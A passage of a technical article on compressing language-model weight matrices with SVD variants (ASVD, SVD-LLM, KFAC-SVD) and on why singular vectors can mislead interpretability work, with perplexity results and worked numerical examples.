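| No compression | 5.68 | 6.14 |
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | – |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 65.09 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 10.14 |
| KFAC-SVD | – | 8.49 |

Compressing LLaMA-7B with plain SVD badly damages it, even at 95% of its original size. Yuan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,800 when they compressed every layer equally. Choosing the ranks layer by layer lowered this to 136, and also accounting for activation scales lowered it to 5.78. The researchers attribute the damage to channels with unusually large activations, where a small error in the weights becomes a large error in the output.

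*AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison, because it changes only which error the truncation minimises. Compressing LLaMA-7B to 80% of its size gave a perplexity of about 20,000 when the truncation minimised the error in the weights, and 7.89 when it minimised the error in the outputs. With plain SVD, which minimises the error in the weights, the compressed model's internal outputs were almost perpendicular to the original ones from the first layers on.

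Compression with plain SVD did much less damage to larger LLaMA models. When Wang and colleagues used it to remove 20% of the parameters, perplexity was 20,061 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 946 for the 13-billion, 54 for the 30-billion and 11.27 for the 65-billion. The last figure is still about three times the uncompressed model's. Rankings by singular value may therefore be less misleading in large models, although results from one model family cannot establish that.

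The remaining weights can also still be useful when perplexity is catastrophic. Sinha and Fleuret briefly trained the truncated matrices of each transformer block together to match the original block's output. This lowered the perplexity of the plain SVD version from about 20,000 to 7.35, compared with 6.89 for the version that started from activation-weighted matrices.

*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether lower weight error helps at all. Its method chose the compressed attention-output matrices of Pythia-1.4B jointly across layers. The method's weight error was reportedly 37% lower than SVD-LLM's, but its perplexity was 159, compared with SVD-LLM's 50, and its total output error was three times as high. However, the setting that the paper's theory equates with SVD-LLM reached a perplexity of 140 when installed in the model, so the weight error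 and perplexity given for SVD-LLM may come from different versions of the baseline.

### The limits of weighting by activations

Errors of equal size in a layer's output can affect the loss by different amounts. In the example with 10 and 1 on the diagonal, suppose the loss is 200 times as sensitive to squared errors in the first output as in the second. The first piece then matters twice as much as the second (200 × 0.01 against 1), which restores the original order.

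KFAC-SVD deals with this by weighting both sides of the matrix, using the same K-FAC estimate as the curvature edit of OLMo-2. It decomposes

G^(1/2) W A^(1/2)

where A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and G is the same average for the gradients at its outputs. Setting G to the identity matrix gives SVD-LLM's criterion. At 70% of Llama-3-8B's size, the extra weighting reduced perplexity from 34.64 to 16.23. The estimate of G has to be good, though. A rival method that fitted both matrices to at most a few hundred whole-sequence gradients reached 41,799 in the same test. *IO-SVD* (2026) also weights inputs and outputs, and reports lower perplexity than ASVD and SVD-LLM at several compression levels.

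Any such ranking also depends on the sample text, so a direction may look unimportant only because the sample rarely activated it. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression* took its samples from Wikipedia. Compressing Llama-3-8B to 90% of its size with SVD-LLM raised perplexity by about two thirds on other Wikipedia text, but more than quadrupled it on general web text, from 9.47 to 39.63. In Mistral-7B, the cruder ASVD gave higher perplexity than SVD-LLM on Wikipedia (9.14 against 6.46) but lower perplexity on web text (13.41 against 15.07).

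Weighting the SVD by activations does not make its pieces correspond to mechanisms. If the dog and wolf features occur independently and equally often, the activation-weighted SVD of the earlier matrix still returns one piece that promotes both words and one that contrasts them. It ranks directions by how much they improve the approximation, and it still requires them to be perpendicular, now in the rescaled space.

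### Factors that can change together

For any invertible matrix M, replacing a head's key matrix W_K with MW_K and its query matrix W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves every attention score unchanged. Suppose both matrices are diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so their product has entries 4 and 1. If M is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5, the key matrix's entries become 4 and 0.5, and the query matrix's become 1 and 2. The product is unchanged, but the key matrix now looks almost rank one, and the strongest direction of the query matrix has become its weakest.

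Models that rotate queries and keys to encode position allow fewer such changes. Each rotated pair of coordinates can still be scaled up in the keys and down in the queries, unless the model also normalises the queries and keys.

In a ReLU network, single neurons can be rescaled in the same way as whole layers. If the input matrix is the 2 by 2 identity, multiplying one neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 changes the input matrix's singular values from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1. The smooth nonlinearity in GPT-2 doesn't allow this exactly, but the MLPs in Llama models do, because they multiply the nonlinear part by a second, linear set of neuron inputs, whose weights can be rescaled against the output weights.

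Rescaling a whole layer leaves α unchanged, but rescaling individual directions or neurons by different factors can change it. Suppose the squared singular values λ of a QK product follow a power law with exponent 2. If each λ is split so that the key matrix has squared singular values λᵗ and the query matrix has λ^(1−t), the exponents are 1 + 1/t for the keys and 1 + 1/(1 − t) for the queries.

| Share given to the keys (t) | α of key matrix | α of query matrix | Average |
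|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 11 | 6.6 |

All three rows describe the same attention head, so the network has the same output for any given input, and the same accuracy, in each case. By the usual reading of α, however, the query matrix in the first row is well trained and the one in the last row has learned very little. An exponent computed from a single factor therefore can't measure what the network does.

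The correlations between α and accuracy can still be real, because the split in a trained network isn't random. Weight decay favours factors that share each singular value equally, as in the first row, so models trained by the same recipe may end up with comparable splits. Comparisons between models with different optimizers, starting weights or weight decay are less reliable. The argument is also weaker against using α to set learning rates, because a rescaled network computes the same function but responds differently to further training.

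Analyzing the QK and OV products avoids the arbitrary split of each product into two factors. But the products have no Marchenko–Pastur baseline, and their low rank leaves few singular values for fitting a tail. Alternatively, one can rebalance the factors so that they share each singular value equally, and rescale the neurons of a ReLU layer so that each neuron's input and output weights have equal norms.

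### Nonlinear steps and several matrices

Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number x, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input matrix is the column (1, −1) and the output matrix is the row (1, 1). Each has rank one, so its SVD is a single term that is unique up to sign and describes the matrix exactly. The input matrix writes along (1, −1) and the output matrix reads along (1, 1), which are perpendicular directions, so the product of the two matrices is zero. Comparing the singular vectors would suggest that nothing the input matrix writes affects the output, because the comparison leaves out the ReLU between the two matrices.

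A researcher can instead replace the nonlinear step with its linear equivalent for a particular input and decompose the result. This correctly gives multiplication by 1 when x is 3 and by −1 when x is −3, but each result holds only for inputs that activate the same neurons. Averaging these multipliers over positive and negative inputs gives zero again.

The singular vectors of linear parts can also mislead when the parts work together. Suppose that two heads attend to the same token and that their OV matrices have diagonals of (5, 1) and (−5, 1). In each head, the first piece has 96% of the sum of squares. When the residual stream adds the heads' outputs, the two strong pieces cancel and the weak ones leave a diagonal of (0, 2). Deleting the strong piece from one head would have a large effect, because nothing would then cancel the other head's strong piece. Someone who saw that effect could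 easily conclude that the pair's purpose is to write along the first direction, even though the two heads together normally write nothing there.

Decomposing the sum of the two matrices solves this example, but only when both heads attend to the same token with the same weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* objects more generally that SVD works on one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers. Its method decomposes all the weights together. In toy models, it has recovered mechanisms that span layers.

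### How much of this affects real models

Some of these problems certainly occur in trained networks. The compression results show that inputs use some directions far more than others, and the architecture guarantees both nonlinear steps and interchangeable factors. The embedding matrix of GPT-2 medium represents 50,257 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. It is much harder to say how often superposition or forced orthogonality distorts the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices, because that requires knowing the true mechanisms.

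OV products avoid the problems of nonlinear steps and arbitrary factors, and the singular values were reasonably well spaced in the one matrix that Millidge and Black discussed. Another commenter on their post suggested that low rank might also make a head specialise in a few features, which would then interfere less. By this reasoning, OV and QK products should have more readable singular vectors than MLP matrices. The word lists support this for OV products at best, since QK products gave no useful lists.

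Even in a head with few features, forced orthogonality can distort the singular vectors if the mechanisms are similar in strength. Unrelated directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, but not exactly. In 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. Suppose that two mechanisms have input directions with this overlap and perpendicular output directions. If one is twice as strong as the other, the output singular vectors are within about 1 degree of the true directions. If their strengths differ by 4%, the error is 19 degrees, and if they are equal, the SVD again returns the sum and the difference. If the input directions were exactly perpendicular, the 4% difference would cause no error.

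Millidge and Black suggested, in reply to a commenter, that superposition may be less of a problem when similar features lie close together, because a singular vector might then represent a useful average of them. For example, suppose a matrix maps three separate inputs to output directions with cosines of 0.8 between them. The largest singular value is 1.61, and its output direction is only 21 degrees from each of the three, so it would be a fair label for the group. The other two singular values are equal, at 0.45, so the directions that distinguish the members are arbitrary. This could explain why so many singular vectors have a recognisable theme, but the theme would be coarser than the features the network uses.

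The best evidence for singular vectors comes from the single OV pieces that Merullo and colleagues linked to the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small. A badly mixed set of vectors would probably have spread that signal over many pieces. This suggests that the SVD can isolate a strong mechanism in a low-rank product, as it did for the stronger mechanism in the dog and wolf example. The result is little evidence about weaker signals in the same heads.

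Merullo and colleagues describe their decomposition as similar in spirit to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The literature still seems to lack a direct comparison of the two on the same layer. One could measure how closely each output singular vector of an OV matrix matches its nearest autoencoder feature, then repeat the measurement after randomly rotating the vectors within their 64-dimensional space. If the singular vectors matched no better than the rotated ones, the space would be meaningful but the individual vectors would not. Autoencoder features can be wrong too, so the same test would be more convincing in a network whose designers had planted mechanisms in it.
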